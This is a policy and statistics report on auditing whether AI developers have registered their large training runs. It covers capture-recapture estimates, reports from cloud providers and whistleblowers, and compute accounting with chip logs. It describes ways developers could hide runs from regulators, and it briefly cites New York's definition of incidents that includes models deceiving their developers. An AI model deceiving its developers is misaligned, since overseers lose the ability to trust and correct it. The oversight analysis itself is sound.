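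The estimate can also be too high. An open-source developer who has never heard of the law may be on every public list but not on the registry, while a company may notify the European Commission of a model that it has not announced. Many such cases would make the overlap between the lists too small. Among released models, fame probably has a larger effect, in the opposite direction.

*On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that makes the independence assumption explicit. In the formula, φ (phi) is the chance that a registered model is on the independent list, divided by the same chance for an unregistered model. In the example, the formula simplifies to N = 20 + 10φ.

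| φ | Estimated total | Models on neither list | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26 | 0 | 77% |
| 1 (independent lists) | 30 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 24 | 40% |

All four rows fit the counts of 20, 18 and 12 equally well, so the checker has to judge from outside knowledge how much more visible registered models are. The Census Bureau reduces this problem by choosing its survey sample itself. But nobody can draw a random sample of all large AI models, because that would require the complete list whose length the checker is trying to estimate.

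### What more lists add

With a third list, a checker can detect some of the dependence between the other two. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* estimated the number of breast cancer patients using a pathology registry, a screening programme and records of medical team meetings. Comparing the lists in pairs gave estimates of 958, 814 and 766. The highest came from the screening and meeting lists. Using the pathology registry, the researchers found that patients on one of those two lists were less likely than others to be on the other, which raised the estimate. They merged those two lists, compared the merged list with the pathology registry, and estimated 803 patients.

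The usual way to handle more complicated dependence is a log-linear model. It predicts how many entries have each pattern of presence and absence, such as "on the first and third lists only". The logarithm of each prediction is a sum of terms, with one for each list and others for combinations of lists that overlap more or less than expected by chance. Three lists have seven visible patterns, too few to estimate every possible term. Statisticians therefore normally leave out the term for all three lists, which means assuming that any two lists are associated to the same degree among entries on the third list as among entries missing from it.

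Suppose the checker in the earlier example finds a second independent list, with 15 models. One of them is new, so there are now 27 known models.

| Where the model appears | Models |
|---|---|
| All three lists | 9 |
| Registry and first independent list | 3 |
| Registry and second independent list | 3 |
| Both independent lists | 2 |
| Registry only | 5 |
| First independent list only | 4 |
| Second independent list only | 1 |

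The new list contains nine of the 12 models that were on both of the earlier lists, but only five of the 14 that were on just one. This suggests that well-known models turn up everywhere and that the first estimate of 30 was too low. The standard log-linear model multiplies the counts for models on one list or all three, and divides by the counts for models on exactly two:

(9 × 5 × 4 × 1) ÷ (3 × 3 × 2) = 10

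This gives ten unseen models and a total of 37. But the total would have been 48 if the second independent list had contained two new models, and 26 if it had contained none. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that standard log-linear models need at least one entry in every pattern, which a population of about 30 may not provide.

Choosing a model is difficult even when the population is large. Jones and colleagues analysed lists of 192,551 people in England who used heroin or crack cocaine, taken from records of drug treatment, arrests and probation. Four log-linear models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule would have selected the highest total, which implied that 2.7 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, a rate experts considered infeasible. Adding a fourth list raised the best-fitting model's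 estimate to 1.6 million.

Zhang and colleagues used simulated data with a true total of 5,000 to test the usual rule for choosing a model. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the rule nearly always selected a model whose estimates averaged 8,053. Estimates from real registries can be less sensitive to the choice of model. *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* estimated from five sources that 18.9 per cent of patients were missing, while other methods gave between 15.8 and 35.7 per cent.

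The statistician Anne Chao took a more cautious approach and looked for a minimum number of unseen entries. Let f1 be the number of entries seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. Her bound is

unseen entries ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

When many entries have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. If every entry turned up at the same average rate r, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting chance events, would give the chances of seeing it zero, one or two times as e^−r, r × e^−r and r² × e^−r ÷ 2. The square of the middle chance is twice the product of the other two, so the number of unseen entries would equal f1² ÷ (2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of entries seen exactly once and exactly twice. If some entries are more visible than others, as when some models are famous and others obscure, the expected number unseen is at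 least this high, so the formula still gives a lower bound.

When there are only a few lists, the bound must be multiplied by (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of lists. This assumes the lists are of similar length. In the example with three lists, ten models appear once and eight appear twice, so the minimum is 2/3 × 10² ÷ (2 × 8), or about four unseen models, for a total of at least 31. This figure can still be higher than the true one, either by chance in a small population or because the lists share fewer entries than independent lists would.

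The true number may also be far above the minimum. *Estimating the size of hidden populations from register data* used this approach on Swedish records of care for substance misuse, in which 75 people appeared once and 55 twice. The estimated total was 313, which the researchers called a substantial underestimate. People who had been in care once were much more likely to be there again, so too few people had a single record. The same could happen with AI models, because a model that appears in one ranking attracts the attention of people who compile others.

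### Publishing an estimate

Statisticians disagree about whether to publish an estimate that depends on an untestable assumption. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue that every estimate needs an assumption about how the entries on the lists relate to those on no list. Two models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well and give very different totals. The researchers therefore want statisticians to state the assumption, justify it from what they know about the lists, and publish no estimate if they cannot justify it.

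Manrique-Vallier (2023), in *Discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption"*, calls this advice "nihilistic". He argues that some useful assumptions have no simple interpretation and that limited knowledge is better than none. His main example is the number of people killed in the Kosovo war, now known to be 10,401. A 2002 analysis using log-linear models estimated 10,356, with an interval from 9,002 to 12,122. The critics kept only the assumption about the highest-order term and estimated 16,941. They blamed the assumption, but Manrique-Vallier points out that their interval ran from 5,304 to 28,579, so the estimate may simply have been imprecise.

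He also simulated data that could not show whether the lists missed 18.6 or 28.8 per cent of the population. More data did not settle which figure was right, but the results stayed within a fairly narrow range that included both. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2024), in *Rejoinder to the discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption"*, responded to comments on their paper, including those on how to test an estimate against different assumptions.

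The Kosovo example shows that the method can work, but one success doesn't show how often it does. The Kosovo lists also covered thousands of deaths, while a regulator with 30 models has much less data and no true total to check against. Manrique-Vallier's argument is a good reason to publish a range like the one in the table of φ values, with the assumption behind each figure, but it doesn't justify announcing that exactly four models are missing. If the regulator cannot defend any range, it can say so. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) accepts as a valid finding that the evidence does not support even a rough estimate.

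In the two-list example, the regulator should start with the six models on the independent list but not on the registry. If it confirms that all six should have been registered, the registry has at least six omissions and covers at most 77 per cent of the models. The regulator can add that, if the lists are independent, about four more models are missing from both, and that the number is probably higher if famous models are more likely to be on both lists. This is a cautious lower bound on ordinary omissions, such as those of developers who released a model and overlooked the law. It does not estimate how many training runs developers have concealed, because the counts would be 20, 18 and 12 whether they had concealed none or ten.

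## Reports from compute providers, business partners and employees

Comparing lists cannot reveal a model that nobody outside the company has written about. But few companies can carry out a large training run alone. A cloud company may rent them the chips, other firms may build products on the finished model, and employees do the work. If any of them reports what they know, the regulator can find out about the run even if the developer doesn't disclose it.

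Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of failing to register a training run, and its cloud company has a 10 per cent chance of failing to report it. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that the regulator hears from neither is 2 per cent. That chance rises to 10 per cent if the cloud company stays silent half the time when the developer does, perhaps to keep it as a customer. If the developer owns the chips, there is no cloud company to report the run, so the chance stays at 20 per cent.

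Unlike a capture–recapture estimate, a cloud company's report of a large job by an unregistered customer also identifies someone the regulator can contact.

### Evidence from taxation

The best evidence on reports from a second source comes from income tax. Employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid people, and those people also declare the income themselves. The authority learns of other income, such as a shopkeeper's takings, only if the taxpayer declares it.

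*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was so little evasion to correct.

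The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not which income had a third-party report. Some of the difference between the two kinds of income could therefore be due to differences between the people who earn them. But auditors probably miss more evasion where they have no outside record, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, finds the same pattern. It estimates that taxpayers misreport 55 per cent of income that has little or no third-party reporting, such as the earnings of many small businesses. The rate falls to 6 per cent when a third party reports most of the income, and to 1 per cent when the payer also withholds tax. These rates are for tax years 2014 to 2016, the period that CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* gives for the 1 per cent rate. They are old, but the IRS's newer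 *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) relies largely on the same audits.

A cloud company that reports its large customers is most like a payer in the 6 per cent group, since it reports the transaction but doesn't withhold tax. There are three reasons not to expect the same 6 per cent for AI registries. The tax figures measure missing income, not missing taxpayers. An employer also has a reason to report wages, because it normally deducts them from its taxable profit, whereas a cloud company gains nothing by reporting a customer that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it. Finally, a tax authority can match the two reports by the taxpayer's identification number, but a regulator of AI developers would have to match company names unless it gave each developer a number and the cloud companies recorded it.

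### What a compute provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examine how compute providers could help enforce AI rules. They used privacy policies, public documents and conversations with large and small providers to find out what these companies know about their customers.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
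|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| How heavily each chip is working | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
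| The customer's code and training data | No | Not applicable |

Compute providers' billing records are the most useful for checking a registry. They show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the size of any training run it could have done on them. The customer can't easily understate these figures, because the provider would then be paid for fewer chips than it supplied.

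Few customers rent enough chips for a large training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent of their top speed. That number seems high, because about 38,000 would be enough if each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the H100's advertised speed for this kind of work. In either case, a provider could list the customers who rent that many chips without looking at anyone's code.

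Such a list would include companies that don't have to register. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 200 days and runs each at 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 operations per second. That is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, above New York's threshold. But the customer may have used half of those operations to answer users' questions and the rest to train five smaller models. The billing record doesn't show how the chips were used, so it only justifies asking the customer, which could answer by showing that it had trained several small models.

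### Identifying customers and reporting large jobs

A report is of little use if the regulator cannot tell who the customer is. The company that signs the contract may be a subsidiary or a reseller, while the registry lists the parent. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, so the law requires them to establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". For risky customers, they also look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the account.

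Heim and colleagues think that compute providers could do the same for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. These customers are few, so providers can investigate each one properly. They would need to, because much of the information they collect when a customer opens an account is easy to fake, and AI tools can now produce convincing identity documents.

Once a provider knows its large customers, the law can require it to keep records for the regulator to request, report customers whose behaviour looks suspicious, or report every customer above a certain amount of compute. Keeping records helps only if the regulator already suspects somebody. Reporting only suspicious customers protects the privacy of the others but depends on the provider's judgement. Reporting every customer above the threshold is the most useful for checking completeness, because only this option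 gives the regulator a list to compare with the registry name by name.

Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could ask a developer for proof that it has notified the government before giving it access to enough chips for a run above the threshold. Like tax withholding, this check takes place before the transaction is complete. A developer that had forgotten to notify would find out before training began. Whether the law should require providers to turn away customers without this proof is a question about the design of the registration rules.

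Once New York publishes its list of filers, a provider could make this check there without any new disclosure by the customer. But a filing would show only that the customer was registered, whereas a receipt for an EU notification would concern a specific model. In either case, a customer could describe a job as small when booking chips and then extend it, so the provider would also have to compare later use with the customer's description.

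### What became of the American proposal

The United States came close to requiring some of this with a rule the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run formal customer identification programmes.

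The identity checks began with an executive order of January 2021 about cyberattacks. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI added a duty for providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a very powerful model. The duty did not cover American customers, because the order already required developers to report their own runs. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to report American customers too, so that the government could check developers' reports against providers' records.

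The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws, still described it as a proposal, based on a text collected in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. No final version or formal withdrawal seems to have followed.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a different rule that makes some companies check who uses their chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but apparently could rent them in data centres elsewhere. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows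 that its chips are going to a data centre that will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

Suppliers have to ask whether the data centre's customers include such companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that if a data centre withholds the information, the government will presume they knew of a prohibited use. A registry could borrow this approach, so that customers who refuse to tell their cloud company whether they have registered are among the first the regulator contacts.

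The threshold is low compared with those of AI registries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The checks should therefore cover any restricted company that is renting enough of these chips abroad to train a frontier model.

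But the rule is about exports, and it doesn't produce a list of large training runs. It doesn't cover an American developer that rents chips in Texas. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it. A regulator that wants regular reports from cloud companies would be safer with an explicit statute.

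### Confidentiality and cost

The 2024 proposal met strong objections. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal's definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover almost any online service that lets users enter information. It also thought the government had offered no real evidence that the rule would work. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that little public information about the threat was available even after nearly a decade of official emergency, so it was unclear whether the benefits would justify the cost.

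These are good objections to checking every foreign customer of every cloud service, but they are much weaker against a duty limited to customers who rent tens of thousands of AI chips. Very few providers can supply that many, and identifying such a customer costs little compared with what the customer pays.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbids cloud companies to give the government information such as a subscriber's email address and payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. The proposal would have required them to disclose this information when they learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model. A narrower rule would not remove this problem. CDT asked the Commerce Department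 to drop the requirement, exempt companies covered by the Act, or explain how to reconcile the two.

In response to general privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues argue that their proposals apply to a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than businesses. That is true of European data protection law, but it doesn't answer CDT's point about the American statute. Proof of notification avoids more of the problem, because the customer gives the provider a receipt and the provider sends nothing to the government.

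Reports from compute providers could also reveal commercial secrets. A rival that learned how many chips a developer had rented, and when, could guess when the developer's next model was due. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking only for the customer's identity and a broad range for the amount of compute, which is all it needs to find a missing entry.

### Jobs spread over several providers

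A developer could divide its training among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a job above the threshold. Banks call it "structuring" when criminals similarly break one payment into several small ones.

Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult for a developer to stay below the reporting threshold by splitting a training run across providers. They reason that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train today's models, a developer training the next generation would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers are large enough, and training across them would be slow and awkward.

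This argument works for a run of 10^27 operations and a reporting level of 10^26, but not for a run just above the level. A developer could divide 1.2 × 10^26 operations between two providers, and neither would have to report. The regulator could address this by making providers report at a lower level than the one for developer registration. If providers reported every customer above 10^25 operations, a developer would need at least 12 of them to hide the same run. The regulator would also receive many more reports about customers who had no duty to register, so it would have to add up each customer's totals across providers before deciding whom to contact.

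Adding up the providers' totals works only if every provider has identified the customer correctly. Three subsidiaries with accounts at three providers look like three small customers until someone notices that they have the same owner. The regulator is better placed than the providers to notice this. Reporting to the regulator instead of to each other also lets providers avoid sharing client information with competitors, which could raise antitrust problems.

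A reporting rule also has to say what counts as one computing facility. The new export rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, even if they are in different places. A registry law that counted each building separately could miss a large facility spread across several buildings.

### Developers that own their chips

The most serious limit of reports from compute providers is that some developers don't rent their computing. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider with shared interests have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They would apply the same duties to a company that supplies chips only to itself, so that it couldn't avoid them by saying it had no customers. That would close a legal loophole,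 but Google's data-centre division would be reporting on Google's research division, so the report wouldn't be independent.

Outside providers have no billing records for models that a company trains on its own computers. This gap matters little for a list of developers, since Google is unlikely to be missing from New York's, but it matters a good deal for a list of models or runs. A large company could register and declare its public models but leave out an internal one. For in-house computing, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

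### Reporting only the discrepancies

A second party can be required to report only where its own information differs from the register. In Britain, companies declare the people who control them to Companies House, the official company register. Banks, lawyers and accountants already have to check who controls their clients under anti-money-laundering rules, and since January 2020 they have also had to tell Companies House when their findings differ from the register.

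An AI registry could use the same arrangement. A cloud company would look up its largest customers on New York's public list and report only those it couldn't find to the state's AI office. It would disclose nothing about the others, which should make the duty easier to accept than general reporting. The method requires a list that the cloud company can check, so it wouldn't work for EU notifications unless the Commission gave cloud companies a way to check them.

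The drawback is that when a cloud company sends no reports, a regulator can't tell whether all its large customers are registered or the company hasn't checked. The regulator could deal with this by requiring a short annual statement of how many customers the company had checked and how many were missing from the register. A statement that it had checked forty and found none missing would be evidence about the register's completeness. The British duty was also made for a slightly different purpose. It mostly concerns companies that are registered with the wrong details, whereas an unregistered developer has no entry at all.

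### Employees

Employees are sometimes the only check on a company that trains on its own chips, because no other firm bills it for the run. A large run also involves many people. If 200 employees know about an undeclared run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if only 20 employees know, or if 200 know but each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting. Protecting people who speak up can therefore matter as much as the number who know. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which overstates the chance of a report, because colleagues have the same managers, lawyers and share options.

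California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some of these people since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company's lawyers, its accountants and the engineers who run its chips are probably the most likely to know that it has not registered, and many of them may not be covered.

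SB 53 doesn't set up a registry either. An employee in San Francisco who reported a missing New York filing would not be reporting a breach of SB 53, and would normally have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

An employee also has to know about an omission to report it. In New York this should be simple once the list is public, because anyone can look for their employer's name. In the EU, most staff would be unable to tell whether their company had notified the Commission of a particular model.

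### Complaints from business partners and the public

The European Commission has several channels for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. When it announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it said it had launched a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, according to The Brussels Times. Downstream providers, which build AI systems on another firm's general-purpose model, have a separate channel.

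Downstream providers are useful sources of reports because the Act entitles them to certain documents from the model's developer. A provider that asks for those documents and doesn't receive them has a reason to complain, and its complaint may draw attention to a developer that has also ignored its other duties. However, downstream providers can't report a model that the developer has never offered to anyone.

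New York's channel is narrower. Section 1422 of the RAISE Act requires the state's AI office to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The New York State Legislature defines these as certain thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. This definition doesn't cover a missing registration, and neither section 1422 nor the filing rules in section 1428 sets up a channel for reporting an unregistered developer.

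Anyone can still write to the office or the Attorney General, and nothing in those sections forbids either from acting on the letter. But the Act doesn't require anyone to read it. Even for safety incidents, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The Act also rules out private lawsuits, so a company that is paying a larger share of the office's costs because a competitor has stayed off the list can't sue that competitor under the Act.

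Safety reports could still expose an omission by accident. If someone reports an incident involving a frontier model, the office can check whether its developer is on the list. Frontier developers of any size must report their own incidents within 72 hours, so the office may also hear from companies too small to register now but close to the revenue threshold. A question about registration would be easy to add to the public form, but New York City's hiring law produced two complaints in two years, which suggests that the office shouldn't expect many answers.

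## Accounting for the use of known AI chips

A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud bill for a verifier, such as a regulator or an international inspectorate, to check. But the chips can perform only so many operations in a year. The verifier can estimate that limit from the number of chips and ask the company how it used them. Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses add up to the capacity of the known chips. If they fall well short, the chips may have run a workload that the company didn't declare.

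Neither New York's nor the EU's filing rules require a count of chips, although a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on large computing clusters.

Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers who want rival governments to be able to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, developed the accounting method in more detail, partly from interviews with 18 experts. These researchers mostly assume that the government under inspection is willing to spend heavily on deception. A regulator dealing with ordinary companies has an easier task but would use the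 same arithmetic.

### The balance

The calculation has two lines:

capacity = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

unexplained remainder = capacity − declared uses

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Their capacity is about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. The company's declaration might look like this:

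| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Capacity for the year | 12.6 × 10^26 |
| Training of declared models | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Answering users' questions | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.8 × 10^26 |

An undeclared run of 10^26 operations, New York's threshold, would use about 8 per cent of the year's capacity, so it would not fit within the 6 per cent remainder here. But a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would use only 0.8 per cent, and the remainder could hold eight such runs.

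The balance has to include idle time too. If the company claims that all its chips stood idle for three weeks, it accounts for nearly 6 per cent of the year without naming any job. An electricity meter can help confirm the claim, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones.

The length of the period the balance covers also matters. If the company completed an undeclared run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, the run would use 32 per cent of the company's capacity over those days and leave a large gap in a quarterly balance. If the company spread the run over a year, the gap in each quarter would be only 8 per cent.

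Several small remainders can also add up to a large run. If ten companies each have 10^25 operations unexplained, each remainder may look acceptable on its own, but together the companies could have trained a model at New York's threshold of 10^26. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to make this easier. A verifier worried about collusion would have to limit the companies' combined remainder.

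### Why utilisation is the weak point

The number of chips and their top speed are fairly easy to establish. Utilisation is harder, and a small error in estimating it can exceed the compute used in a large training run. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation is worth about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for three runs at the EU threshold. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the chips really average 44, the balance omits 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

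Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Training is more predictable, and developers commonly reach about 50 per cent. Even so, when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day as the temperature changed. One per cent of the capacity in the example is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so this variation is about the size of the run that a European regulator would be looking for.

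The method works much better on smaller fleets. For a company with 10,000 of the same chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take up 79 per cent of the year's capacity, so no plausible error in estimating utilisation could hide it. Unfortunately, the developers most likely to train very large models also have the most chips.

A verifier can avoid estimating the total number of operations by counting chip-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were active. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and there are many ways to measure it. But the verifier then has to decide how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken, which brings utilisation back in:

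chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a company trained its declared models with 5 × 10^26 operations. This takes 347 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 278 million at 50 per cent. If the company reports 40 per cent but secretly achieves 50, it has 69 million chip-hours to spare, enough for an undeclared run of 1.25 × 10^26 operations. If the verifier guards against this by assuming 50 per cent, a company that honestly achieved 40 will seem to have 69 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a company reach the expected efficiency, which would also lower its electricity bill.

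A verifier could also estimate operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips consume by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But that second number varies with the type of arithmetic, the traffic between chip and memory, the temperature and the clock speed, because power rises faster than clock speed. Training programs also often calculate an intermediate result twice because that is quicker than storing it, so the chips perform more operations than the formula for training compute includes. Forbidding this recalculation would remove the discrepancy but make training less efficient.

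The third option is to look at power use over time, since each declared job should have a recognisable pattern. A company might defeat this by compressing an undeclared job so that it leaves the same pattern in fewer hours. Baker and colleagues say the sensors and modelling behind these methods still need research. They think measuring chips from outside is best suited to situations where a fairly small undeclared share would not matter much.

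On these figures, compute accounting might rule out an undeclared run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, but it could not rule out one of 10^25. Inefficient software may also explain a large amount of computing unaccounted for, so such a gap is only a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then inspect the doubtful site more closely, and demand a pause in computing only in an emergency.

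### Logs of what the chips did

The declared uses in the balance need supporting evidence. The obvious source is the operator's own log of which jobs ran on which chips and when. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep such logs for verifiers to check. A log costs little, and the operator needs something like it anyway to run the data centre. But it is another declaration by the same company, so a company that hides a run will presumably leave it out of the log too.

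Shavit proposed that the chips keep the log instead. A large model's weights are spread across the memory of many chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip, copy its share of the weights, and calculate a hash of them, which is a short code that changes completely if the data change even slightly. The company would keep the copy, and the firmware would save the hash in storage that only it can write to. An inspector who later found the hash could demand the matching weights and a full record of the training that produced them. The timing has to be random because the company could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

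This is still only a design. It requires chips that run only approved firmware, and chipmakers that approve only firmware with the logging function. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, so the idea is not far-fetched. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt. Those chips would provide no usage data, which would make the balance less certain.

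Baker and colleagues describe a related system in which chips sign a digital certificate for each job, stating what code and data went into it. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The certificates can't show that a registry is complete if a company can delete the one for a job it wants to hide. One remedy is for the chip to keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in memory that nobody can reset. If the count is 412 and the company hands over 411 certificates, one job is missing.

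All this depends on the chip being secure against its owner, who can keep it in a locked room for years. The record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break the security of an Intel component that had a high security certification. Flaws in hardware are also expensive to correct. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

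### Telling training from other work

If a verifier could recognise training from the outside, it would not need the company's code or weights. Training and answering questions differ in power use, traffic between chips and the precision of the arithmetic. Sensors could measure these differences, and a program could use the measurements to sort jobs into types.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a determined opponent. A company could make its training resemble other work by, for instance, running it 20 per cent slower, and may accept the delay to keep the training secret. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once, while the chips do an approved job, and record the power use. Afterwards the inspector would need only the power readings, and would investigate if they drifted from that baseline. The baseline would presumably need renewing whenever the company changed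 its software, which AI companies do often.

Classification is also too coarse to check a registry of models. A sensor could confirm a company's declaration that half its chips are training without revealing whether they are training only one declared model or an undeclared one as well. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the method as a supplement. It could still help a domestic regulator detect the simplest lie, in which a company reports a large training run as customer traffic.

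The verifier also has to account for uses of AI chips that have nothing to do with AI. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to confirm because anyone can check the result. Scientific simulations are harder to confirm, although common sense can help the verifier spot implausible claims. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

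### Re-running part of a declared job

A company could hide an undeclared training run by declaring fake jobs to account for the chip time the run used. To guard against this, the verifier can rerun part of a declared job and check whether the results match.

Shavit adapted proof-of-learning, a technique Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who had trained a model. During training, the developer saves the complete weights at regular intervals and keeps the data used between saves. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, loads the weights from the start of each, trains on the same data, and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved at the end of the interval. They should be close but won't match exactly, because large computations on AI chips contain small random rounding differences.

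Repeating a small sample can still take a lot of computing. One per cent of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 5 × 10^24, which would keep 1,000 of the chips in the example busy for about 145 days. These chips would also have to be in a facility that both sides trust, because the developer would load its weights and training data there. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". In the proposals, the facility would report only whether the declaration was correct, and no data would leave it.

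Researchers have tested this method more than the others, though only on a small scale, and they soon found ways to fool the original version. Baker and colleagues describe later experiments by Choi and colleagues (2023), who added more tests. One checks whether each saved version of the model has memorized the data it was supposedly trained on most recently. Another requires the developer to use the training data in a random order that the verifier can check, so that the developer can't arrange the data to produce a chosen result.

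One weakness that matters particularly for a balance of compute is that the developer could splice together parts of different runs and present them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one containing the join. If there are 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20, it has only a 2 per cent chance of choosing that one. Quick tests on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, would be a better defence.

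A developer could also pad its declaration. It might report the same job twice, or submit code containing useless calculations that the chips never performed. The result would pass the test, but the job would have used less compute than claimed, leaving chip-hours for something else. Verifiers can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues think useless calculations would be the hardest kind of padding to detect.

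Reinforcement learning is also a problem because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This is a serious limitation for registries, since New York and the EU count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds.

Even if re-running declared jobs worked perfectly, it would only show that those jobs took place. Detecting an undeclared job would also require a reliable figure for capacity.

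### Limiting the links between chips

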